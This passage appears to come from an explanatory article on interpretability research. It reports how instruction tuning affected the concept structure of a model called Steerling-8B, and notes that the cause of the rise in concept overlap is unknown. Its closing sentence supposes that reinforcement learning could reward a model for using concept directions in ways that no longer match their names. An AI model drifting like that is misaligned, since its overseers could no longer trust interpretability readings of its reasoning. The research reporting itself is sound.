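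### Does the structure survive fine-tuning?

Instruction tuning had mixed effects on Steerling-8B. Concepts contributed a slightly larger share of the output and matched their names slightly better, but the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose by 85 per cent, to well above its level after pretraining. When the two groups overlap, an analyst can't clearly tell which one led the model to produce a word. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary documents, but they haven't established the cause.

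This happened even though Madsen and colleagues kept the three concept objectives during instruction tuning. Someone who fine-tunes the released weights will probably use an ordinary objective, which does not train the model to keep the concepts separate or to avoid the residual. Madsen and colleagues also stopped before reinforcement learning, which would be a harder test because it rewards whatever helps the model succeed, including using a concept's direction in ways that no longer match its name.
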